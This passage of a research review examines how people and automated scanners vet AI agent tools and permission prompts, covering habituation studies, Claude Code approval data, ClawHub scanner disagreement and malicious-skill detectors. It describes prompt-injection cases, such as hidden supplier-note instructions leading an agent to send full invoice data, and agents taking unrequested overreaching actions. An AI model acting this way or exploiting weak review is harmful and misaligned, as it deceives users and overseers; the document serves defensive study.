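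Three annotators reading the `search_notes` manifest from the first section would almost certainly agree that the tool reads a user's notes and changes nothing. If the developer's server also kept a copy of every note it found, the manifest would be identical, so the annotators would agree on the same labels and all three would be wrong about the tool. Adding more annotators would not help, because they would all be reading the same false description. A dishonest developer has a reason to write clearly, since a vague description might prompt a reviewer to investigate.

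People seem to agree less when they have to judge whether something is acceptable. In *SkillPrivus* (2026), a study of privacy harms in skills, three annotators judged whether individual steps were appropriate. They agreed 83.4% of the time, but they considered almost all the steps appropriate, so they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. Their agreement score, which corrects for chance, averaged only 0.48. The three studies used different items and measures, so this score is only roughly comparable with Yan's 0.88. The lower agreement is consistent with the disputes between Etteib's experts, who had to judge whether a skill was malicious as well as what it could do.

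A marketplace could still use Yan's kind of labelling to choose which tools to examine more closely, if people can reliably identify tools described as able to spend money or read private messages. This labelling would miss a tool whose developer had hidden such an ability, so the marketplace would also need to test some of the tools described as harmless.

### How the predictions from code review have fared

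None of these studies randomly assigned people to different instructions, manifest lengths or base rates, so they can check only some of the predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence from agent tools |
|---|---|
| Even people told to look for harm will miss most of it | Holds in Song's study, where warned participants missed 57 of 80 malicious servers, although those with security roles found slightly more than half. |
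| Asking people to look for harm will raise the detection rate | Untested, because Song's team asked everyone to identify malicious servers and had no unwarned group doing the same task. |
| People will find familiar attacks more easily than ones they have to work out | Weakly supported, since more people could explain tool poisoning than a post-approval change, but explaining an attack is not the same as finding it. |
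| Security habits will matter more than years of experience | Holds in Song's small sample, if a security role is a fair sign of such habits. |
| People who report more real problems will also raise more false alarms | Untested, because Song's team did not report false alarms. |
| Reviewers will neglect scripts and other supporting files | Contradicted for scripts, which technically trained people examined more critically than the instructions. |
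| Reviewers will look less closely at tools from trusted publishers | Supported only by what people said about ratings and badges, since nobody measured how closely they read. |
| Detection will fall for long manifests, late places in the queue and rare attacks | Untested, because no study varied any of these conditions. |

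## Studies of people answering repeated permission prompts

A marketplace reviewer or administrator usually judges a tool once, as their main task at the time. Someone using an agent has to judge its actions one by one while trying to get something else done. Each prompt interrupts that work, and refusing usually delays it further.

A prompt can show the particular recipient or file involved, but it covers only what the agent sends to the tool, not what the server does afterwards. Approving each action can therefore protect people when an agent misuses a tool, but it gives almost no protection against harm a tool does on its developer's server.

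### Habituation to warnings

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt or warning the more often they see it. It differs from the tiredness that may build up during a long code review, because even a well-rested person can stop noticing a familiar message.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, tracked habituation over three weeks. They had 102 students install and rank phone apps every weekday, and told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording sound at any time. A short quiz confirmed that the students knew which four. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, but still became substantially worse at rejecting the forbidden apps. Some may have decided, after several days without harm, that the warnings didn't matter, but that can't fully explain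 the decline, because it was much smaller among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

People can also carry habituation from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how similar the two messages looked, and fatigue did not explain it. This is a good reason to make a prompt about deleting a folder look different from one about listing it.

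Some people never notice permission screens. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and Google did not review the apps. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allowed.

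About a fifth of the laboratory participants knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might be able to protect everyone else by writing reviews. An agent marketplace could likewise let users who notice a problem warn the others, although the warnings would come too late for the first victims.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Yan's labelling of tools, described in the previous section, was a side task in a larger experiment on permission prompts. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same scripted day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach.

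Participants used one of three permission designs:

- **Per-action approval (34 people).** They allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people).** A model let 8 necessary actions through and asked the participant about the other 10, including all the overreach.
- **User-written rules (35 people).** Before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

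The prompts used plain language and included the amount, recipient or data involved. The table shows how often people approved the overreaching actions when prompted.

| Overreaching action | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
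| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
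| **All seven** | **96 of 238 (40%)** | **142 of 308 (46%)** | **133 of 199 (67%)** |

When people had to approve each action, they approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since many people would welcome, for example, a call to confirm their flight even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that call, they approved 32%. Some of the other actions they approved may also have been welcome, especially since no real money or messages were at stake.

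Neither long exposure nor technical jargon can explain these approvals. Participants answered only 18 prompts and took about eight seconds over each. They approved a substantial share of the overreach even when they were fresh and the prompt was clear.

### Why people's own rules protected them less

The group with user-written rules blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% under per-action approval. Yan's adjusted estimate of the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32. The rules also did about 14 points worse than automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

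Participants' rules settled very few decisions in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through, which left 199 for them to decide during the day. They approved 133 of those.

Choosing "ask" explains why the rules didn't help much, but not why this group did worse than people with no rules. If they had approved 40% of the 199 actions, as the per-action group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost the same share as that group. They did worse because they approved actions more readily.

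The experiment can't show why they were more willing. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so those who did see the prompts may already have been more permissive. This can't explain the gap in blocking, though, because that comparison includes the automatic blocks. Participants may also have felt that their rules had dealt with the dangerous cases, but the people under automated review could have felt equally protected by the model, and they approved only 46%.

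Yan's recruitment method doesn't seem to explain the gap. More than half of the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, when Yan was recruiting only for that group. But the gap was even larger, at 25 points, among the participants Yan had assigned at random.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable when participants didn't know what the agent would attempt, because in three of the four categories "never" could have blocked something they needed. In the fourth, private information, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". Before the simulated day, participants had also said what they wanted the agent to do in several specific cases. "Ask" rules later produced 56 prompts for overreaching actions that the participant had said the agent should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

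Fewer prompts were evidently not enough to make people more careful. The rules group answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved more of the overreach. They also felt about as much in control as the other groups, so a company that judged its permission system by user satisfaction would probably not notice the weaker protection.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably harmless, but takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users are approving by reflex.

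Users who approve nearly every request may well be careless, but the approval rate can't prove it. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses 9 of those 10, along with 21 harmless requests that look odd, approves 97% of the total. A careless user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but will usually approve all 10 harmful ones.

Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users therefore don't approve everything, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does. A developer can reject a safe plan because they would rather build the feature another way, but they seldom have a reason to refuse a command that lists files.

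To measure attention, researchers have to add requests they know are harmful and count the refusals. They also need the false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that people refuse. The time people spend on a prompt is less informative, since a developer may need only a second to recognise a familiar command.

### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

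The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. After 50 prompts, testers refused dangerous commands hardly more often than ordinary users refuse Claude Code prompts in general. The two groups are different, but the similar rates suggest that by then the testers were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

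This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%. But Anthropic published it to justify replacing manual prompts with its own classifier, and did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a destroyed file would not have mattered to them. People are probably more careful with their own projects, though they would have to be several times as careful to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

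Yan's participants refused 60% of the overreaching actions under per-action approval, far more than the testers' 13.6%. The two groups saw different requests, but Yan's participants also only had to supervise the agent, while the testers were trying to complete coding tasks. The code review experiments by Braz and colleagues found a similar difference between people told to look for security problems and people who reviewed as usual.

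Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. At the level of severity that includes deleting data from a live database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions under the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain some of this gap. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

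### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some gave more than one answer.

A third said they had become less careful over time. This is probably an underestimate, because people don't always notice their own habituation and may not like to admit it. One interviewee complained that prompts undermine the goal of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

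Many of the practitioners said they reserved their attention for requests that seemed risky. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 64% looked more closely at unexpected requests, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if people can tell which requests are risky. A tool's read-only label may be false, and even a tool that only reads can expose a password or a private message.

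### Turning the prompts off

Permission prompts don't protect people who have turned them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that can do almost anything on a computer.

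Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for ordinary coding, where a developer can undo most mistakes, but it is less reassuring about security. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already sent a private file to someone.

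In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. A few reports involved both.

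These counts can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, since people rarely publish reports about sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also don't show how many disasters prompts prevented. Closer attention could not have solved the problem with the 31 uninformative prompts. One asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code is in the file, so even a careful reader would have learned nothing about the danger from the prompt.

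### Prompts that explain the consequences

A prompt can also mislead when each part of it is accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so the user has to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

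The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55%) | 110 of 120 (92%) | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 23 seconds |
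| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log of events | 39 of 120 (33%) | 105 of 120 (88%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 29 of 120 (24%) | 103 of 120 (86%) | 33 seconds |

For the invoices, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. It repeated the user's original restriction and linked to the events behind the statement. It did not label the action a violation, so participants still had to compare the consequence with the instructions.

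Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals of unsafe requests fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the researchers reorganised the same facts around the consequence. The second drop may not be real, since after adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with both the full log and the reorganised version.

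With the better information, people took about twice as long as with the short description, reported a much heavier workload, and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep reading with that much care. Each person saw only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, so the experiment couldn't measure habituation or the effect of rare attacks.

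The participants also saw only correct statements of the consequences, which a real product would have to work out automatically. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89% of the violations. For the violations it missed, a confidently worded but incomplete summary might be worse than a plain log if it led the user to believe that someone had already checked.

### Asking less often

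Detailed prompts would be more practical if people saw very few of them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user reviews and accepts them together. It asks immediately only about sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had fewer decisions to make. In 11 other tasks, where commands had hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed them in 8. The changes in the other 3 still awaited the user's review, but a user facing a long list of changes at the end of a session may miss them, just as code reviewers often miss problems in large changes.

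Yan proposes that software could learn from repeated decisions. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, for example, the agent could suggest a rule allowing them and continue to ask about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be tired of clicking. Both could be right if the software creates a narrow rule only after the user confirms it. But a habituated user might approve this additional prompt without reading it.

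Another approach is to ask only about irreversible actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% were judged irreversible. That figure may not count reading private data, which can also do permanent harm. If the figure is roughly right, a user would see about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions. With so few prompts, each could look different from routine notifications and include a proper explanation. For third-party tools, the product would also need a more reliable way to identify irreversible actions than the developer's `destructiveHint`.

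## Tests of automated scanners and of reviewers who use them

Anthropic and OpenAI both scan submitted tools automatically, and many tools get no human review. A scanner doesn't get tired or habituated, and a marketplace can afford to run one on every item. But scanners miss harmful tools, and someone has to deal with the harmless ones they flag.

### What each kind of scanner inspects

Malware reputation services check files against existing information about malware. VirusTotal, for example, passes each file to about 70 antivirus programs and services that rate web addresses. It may recognise a known password-stealing program inside a skill, but antivirus programs treat an instruction to email someone's files to a stranger as ordinary text.

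Pattern rules search text and code for fixed signs of danger, such as a command that deletes files or a password left in a script. They need little computing power and are predictable, but they miss anything their writers didn't anticipate. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) tested the rules from Cisco's MCP scanner, deliberately unmodified, on 48 poisoned tool descriptions and 94 harmless ones. The rules caught 10 of the poisoned descriptions (21%) and flagged 6 of the harmless ones (6%).

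Language models can assess whether a tool's instructions fit its stated purpose, so they can detect harm that no rule describes. They also tend to raise many false alarms. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tested many combinations of model and settings. Of these, 98.4% caught at least half of the malicious packages, but 51% flagged more harmless packages than malicious ones.

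None of these methods shows everything a tool does when it runs. If the code stays on the developer's server, a scanner depends on the tool's description as much as a human reviewer does.

### From submission to verdict on ClawHub

ClawHub is the skill marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe how it vets a skill:

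1. The publisher uploads the skill or links to its source.
2. Three scanners examine it. VirusTotal checks the files, a set of pattern rules searches the text and code, and SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, assesses the risks in the instructions and declared abilities, partly with a language model.
3. A further automatic reviewer, ClawScan, reads the three results along with information about the skill's origin and moderation. It gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. For 99.6% of skills, this reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
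4. ClawHub produces a summary called a skill card and publishes approved skills in its catalogue. It has proposed adding a digital signature but had not done so when the study appeared in June 2026.

Koc and colleagues compared the scanners on 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each as of 31 May 2026.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flagged by no other scanner |
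|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 1,821 |
| Pattern rules | 4,434 | 6.6% | 805 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 26,527 |

Together, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills scanned.

The 81.9% figure overstates how much the scanners disagree. SkillSpector flags nearly half of all skills, so most of its flags could not have had a match from the other two scanners. Even if it had flagged every skill that they did, 72% of the flagged skills would still have had only one flag.

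VirusTotal and the pattern rules provide clearer evidence of disagreement because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Together they flagged 9,073 skills, but only 586 (6%) were flagged by both. If their flags had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on about 340 skills by chance.

### Why the scanners disagree

The scanners look for different things, so a skill can easily pass one and fail another. The next table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each of ClawHub's verdict groups.

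| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Pattern rules | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4% | 3% | 33% | 63% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 13% | 12% | 75% | 21% |
| Malicious | 206 | 73% | 13% | 7% | 24% |

A SkillSpector flag often means that a skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong. One skill used the user's existing login to copy meeting notes to their computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub judged it clean because the skill was open about what it did. Both assessments were reasonable. ClawHub uses "suspicious" to mean that people should review a skill before trusting it. It gave that verdict to a genuine television remote control from a known OpenClaw maintainer because the skill did not properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands.

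SkillSpector's 7% for malicious skills is harder to interpret. Koc and colleagues suggest that the evidence against these skills was mostly in program files or the publisher's record, which SkillSpector does not fully examine. However, they counted missing results as "not flagged", and 1,231 skills had no SkillSpector result. These may include some of the 192 malicious skills that SkillSpector apparently passed.

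We also can't work out any scanner's detection rate from the table, because ClawHub's verdict is another automatic judgement, which ClawScan made using the scanners' results. VirusTotal may have flagged 73% of the "malicious" skills because it is good at finding them, or because ClawScan tends to follow VirusTotal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the second, since it found that language models auditing code defer to evidence from other tools. Telling the models to treat reassurances as claims to verify helped at first, but the benefit disappeared on new data.

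SkillSpector and ClawScan also use language models, so they may make the same mistakes. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, warn against treating the verdicts as the truth and suggest having people label the disputed skills. Human labels would help, although the security experts who read Etteib's flagged skills could not agree on about a third of them.

### Skills from unfamiliar sources

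Measuring detection and false alarm rates requires skills with more reliable labels. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on its combined collection of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills to learn which words and letter sequences are typical of each group.

The detectors did well when Wang and colleagues tested them on skills chosen at random from the whole collection. The best one wrongly flagged 9% of harmless skills. The team then held back three entire sources during training and tested the detectors on the 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from those sources. They also ran three existing scanners on the same skills.

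| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained detector | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |

The trained detector still caught nearly all the malicious skills, but mainly because it now flagged most skills of any kind. It had apparently learned what harmless skills looked like in the sources it was trained on, and flagged skills written in an unfamiliar style. SkillFortify flagged a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones, so on this test a skill it flagged was slightly less likely to be malicious than one it didn't.

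These are poor results, but they don't show how the products would perform on a real marketplace. Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, which left out any harmful scripts, and they switched off the part of SkillSpector best suited to reading instructions. The 62.4% also depends heavily on one source, which supplied 455 of the harmless skills and 293 of the 340 false alarms. Harmless skills from a different source might have caused far fewer false alarms.

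The experiment still gives good reason to distrust perfect scores. Mattsson's team also trained detectors, and three of them classified all 142 test descriptions correctly. But every poisoned description came from one research collection and the harmless ones came from public software projects, so the detectors may have learned to recognise the collection. One of them relied on words such as "must" and "should", which an honest developer might also use to tell a model when to call a tool.

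### False alarms and the project around a skill

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) suspected that scanners raise many false alarms because they check a skill without looking at the software project it belongs to. A command to delete a database looks alarming by itself, but may be reasonable in a project for managing test databases.

They first confirmed that results depend heavily on the choice of scanner. On the marketplace Skills.sh, the share of skills flagged ranged from 4% with one scanner to 27% with the team's own GPT-5.3-based analysis. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33. Results for a single scanner can also vary between studies. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills in this study and 8% in the later one by Koc and colleagues, though the skills and the definition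 of a flag may have changed.

Holzbauer and colleagues then took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged as risky, and randomly sampled 3,000 pairings of a skill with a GitHub repository that contained it. They could obtain the repository for 2,887. They used a language model to check whether parts of each skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files fitted together, and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairings (0.52%) remained suspicious. The analysis cost about $24, which a marketplace could easily afford.

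This strongly suggests that most of the flags were false alarms, but 0.52% probably underestimates the share of flagged skills that were malicious. A pairing remained suspicious only if the skill matched the project and the project looked bad. The count could therefore miss a malicious skill added to a respectable but unrelated project. It could also miss one if the attacker wrote a convincing project around it. Another 4.2% of the pairings scored low because the skill fitted its project poorly or the project was immature, and these are also worth checking.

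The manual check was too small to settle the question. Two researchers looked at 18 of the repositories and judged them all benign, but they could easily get that result even if 10% of all the repositories were malicious.

### A detector that reads only a few passages

Reading every skill in full with a capable language model is expensive for a large marketplace, so Etteib and colleagues built a two-stage detector. The first stage splits a skill into its headings, paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A very small language model then processes the whole skill, and the software measures how strongly the model's internal attention focuses on each passage, on the premise that a harmful instruction can only work if a model pays attention to it. In the second stage, a larger model reads the five highest-ranked passages, with a little surrounding text, and decides whether any is malicious.

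The second stage cost an estimated $34 for 134,934 skills, compared with $76 for the same model to read every skill in full. At these prices, a marketplace could rescan everything daily.

Before using the detector on real marketplaces, Etteib and colleagues tested it on 141 skills, 21 of which contained instructions that researchers had planted.

| What the larger model read | Planted instructions caught | False alarms among 120 harmless skills |
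|---|---|---|
| Every passage | 10 of 21 (48%) | 0 |
| Top five passages | 11 of 21 (52%) | 0 |
| Top ten passages | 12 of 21 (57%) | 0 |

The team used the top five on the marketplaces. The first stage kept the planted instruction for 18 of the 21 skills, so choosing passages evidently lost little. In most of the misses, the larger model received the instruction but did not rate it malicious enough. The researchers had set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and a looser one would presumably have caught more. With only 21 malicious skills, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 32% to 72%.

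The paper also reports that the detector caught 109 of 131 confirmed malicious skills (83%) from real marketplaces. This rate isn't comparable with the 52%, because all 131 came from skills already flagged either by this detector or by the same larger model reading them in full. If both had missed another 100 malicious skills in the marketplaces, the detection rate would be 47%, and the data would not show it.

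The same problem affects the comparison with other scanners. On a smaller set of 65 malicious skills from the flagged group, the new detector caught 62, SkillSpector 13 and Cisco's scanner 10. The set could not include any malicious skills that only SkillSpector or Cisco's scanner would have found.

### Reviewers who start from a machine's findings

A marketplace could give the scanner's findings to a human reviewer, who might reject the false alarms and find what the scanner missed. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested a similar arrangement with 29 developers and 12 short programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it work incorrectly.

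The developers completed 24 reviews in each of three conditions. They started with nothing, with a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), or with a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written these last reviews themselves but told the developers that they were generated automatically.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
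| Issues reported, planted or not (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that received comments, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted issues, and developers who started from those reviews found 50%, so the developers added very little. If they had searched as well as developers did unaided and kept everything ChatGPT found, they would have found roughly 71%, assuming that developers and ChatGPT miss issues independently. The AI review therefore seems to have replaced some of their own searching. The extra issues they reported were mostly minor.

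Developers who were given an AI review focused on the lines it mentioned, so different developers commented on more of the same lines. This would make a second reviewer less useful, because both reviewers would tend to look at the lines the scanner had flagged.

The experiment was small, and the differences in time were not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ChatGPT's review runs from half to twice the odds of finding an issue. If half of unaided reviewers would find an issue, between about 33% and 66% of reviewers with ChatGPT's review would find it. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit or serious harm.

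GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the complete reviews are a better guide to what happens when the AI is very good. Reviewers kept nearly all of the AI's findings, so they found nearly everything too, but their detection rate was essentially the same as the AI's. This may be fine for ordinary bugs, but it is more dangerous when an attacker can adjust a tool until a scanner passes it, because the reviewer will then be looking at whatever else the scanner flagged.

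The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which one correct comment helped reviewers find a second bug of the same neglected type. But reviewers given a single comment still have most of the review to do, whereas those given a full review may think it is already done.

### Evidence from working teams since 2024

More recent studies have mostly measured time, acceptance and opinions rather than how many issues reviewers find. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still relied on Tufano's experiment for its evidence that AI reviews do not help people find more of the serious issues.

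The evidence on whether AI assistance saves time in code review is mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled trial with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average review by 23%. But *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of a company where 238 people had access to an AI reviewer, found that proposed changes took longer to close. Both could be true, since a reviewer may finish sooner while the person who proposed the change spends longer answering the AI's comments. A shorter review is an improvement only if the reviewer finds as many problems.

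People don't accept everything an AI reviewer suggests. In the company study, they marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) that projects adopted only 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Tufano's developers kept an average of 89% of ChatGPT's findings, but keeping a comment in a review takes no effort, unlike changing code, and approving a tool that a scanner has passed is similarly effortless.

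Labels on code may influence people without their noticing. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written. Even those who said they treated all code alike tended to glance at the labelled parts. A scanner's warning would probably attract more attention, because it reports a problem and this label did not.

Developers also seem to like starting with an AI review, which may narrow their search. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

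In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who trusted AI to clear up many of the defects were more comfortable reviewing at a high level. That is sensible if the AI catches the defects, but the important defect in an agent tool may be one sentence in a long instruction file, which a high-level review would probably miss.

### Testing reviewers with wrong verdicts

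A test of manifest reviewers should include cases in which the scanner is wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) provides a good model. Its 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails, and some of the analysts could see an AI agent's verdicts. Each set included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless and one harmless email it had supposedly judged malicious.

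Researchers could do the same with agent tools, showing one group of reviewers the scanner's findings and another only the manifests. Tufano's results suggest that the first group will catch more of the harmful manifests that the scanner flagged and fewer of those it passed. The prediction would be wrong if the first group caught at least as many of the passed ones as the second.

Everyone in such a test has to see the whole queue. The phishing product normally closes emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. A marketplace that sends its reviewers only flagged tools works in much the same way, and even perfect reviewers could not raise its detection rate above the scanner's.

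## Malicious tools found in agent marketplaces

Estimates of how many published skills are dangerous range from more than one in three to about one in 1,000, largely because researchers have counted different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness or a risky feature, which may be an honest mistake. A suspicious skill shows signs of bad intent that nobody has confirmed. A confirmed malicious skill is one that people have examined and judged deliberately harmful.

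### The same two marketplaces, a month apart

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, used software to examine 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and reported that 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. *Do Not Mention This to the User* started from 98,380 skills in the same two marketplaces and is the source of the 157 malicious skills that Yang's team later rechecked. Four researchers worked on both studies, so the difference in results doesn't reflect a disagreement between rival teams.

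| | Skills collected in December 2025 | Skills collected in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 31,132 | 98,380 |
| Flagged by software | 8,126 (26.1%) | 4,287 (4.4%) |
| Showed suspicious behaviour when run | Not tested | 762 (0.8%) |
| Confirmed malicious | Not tested | 157 (0.16%) |

Liu and colleagues used "vulnerability" to cover malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, and they acknowledge that their software can't reliably tell these apart. A skill counted as vulnerable if it requested more permissions than it needed or didn't specify exact versions of the software it relied on. In a sample sorted by purpose, 67.4% of security testing skills counted as vulnerable, partly because such tools are supposed to do risky things.

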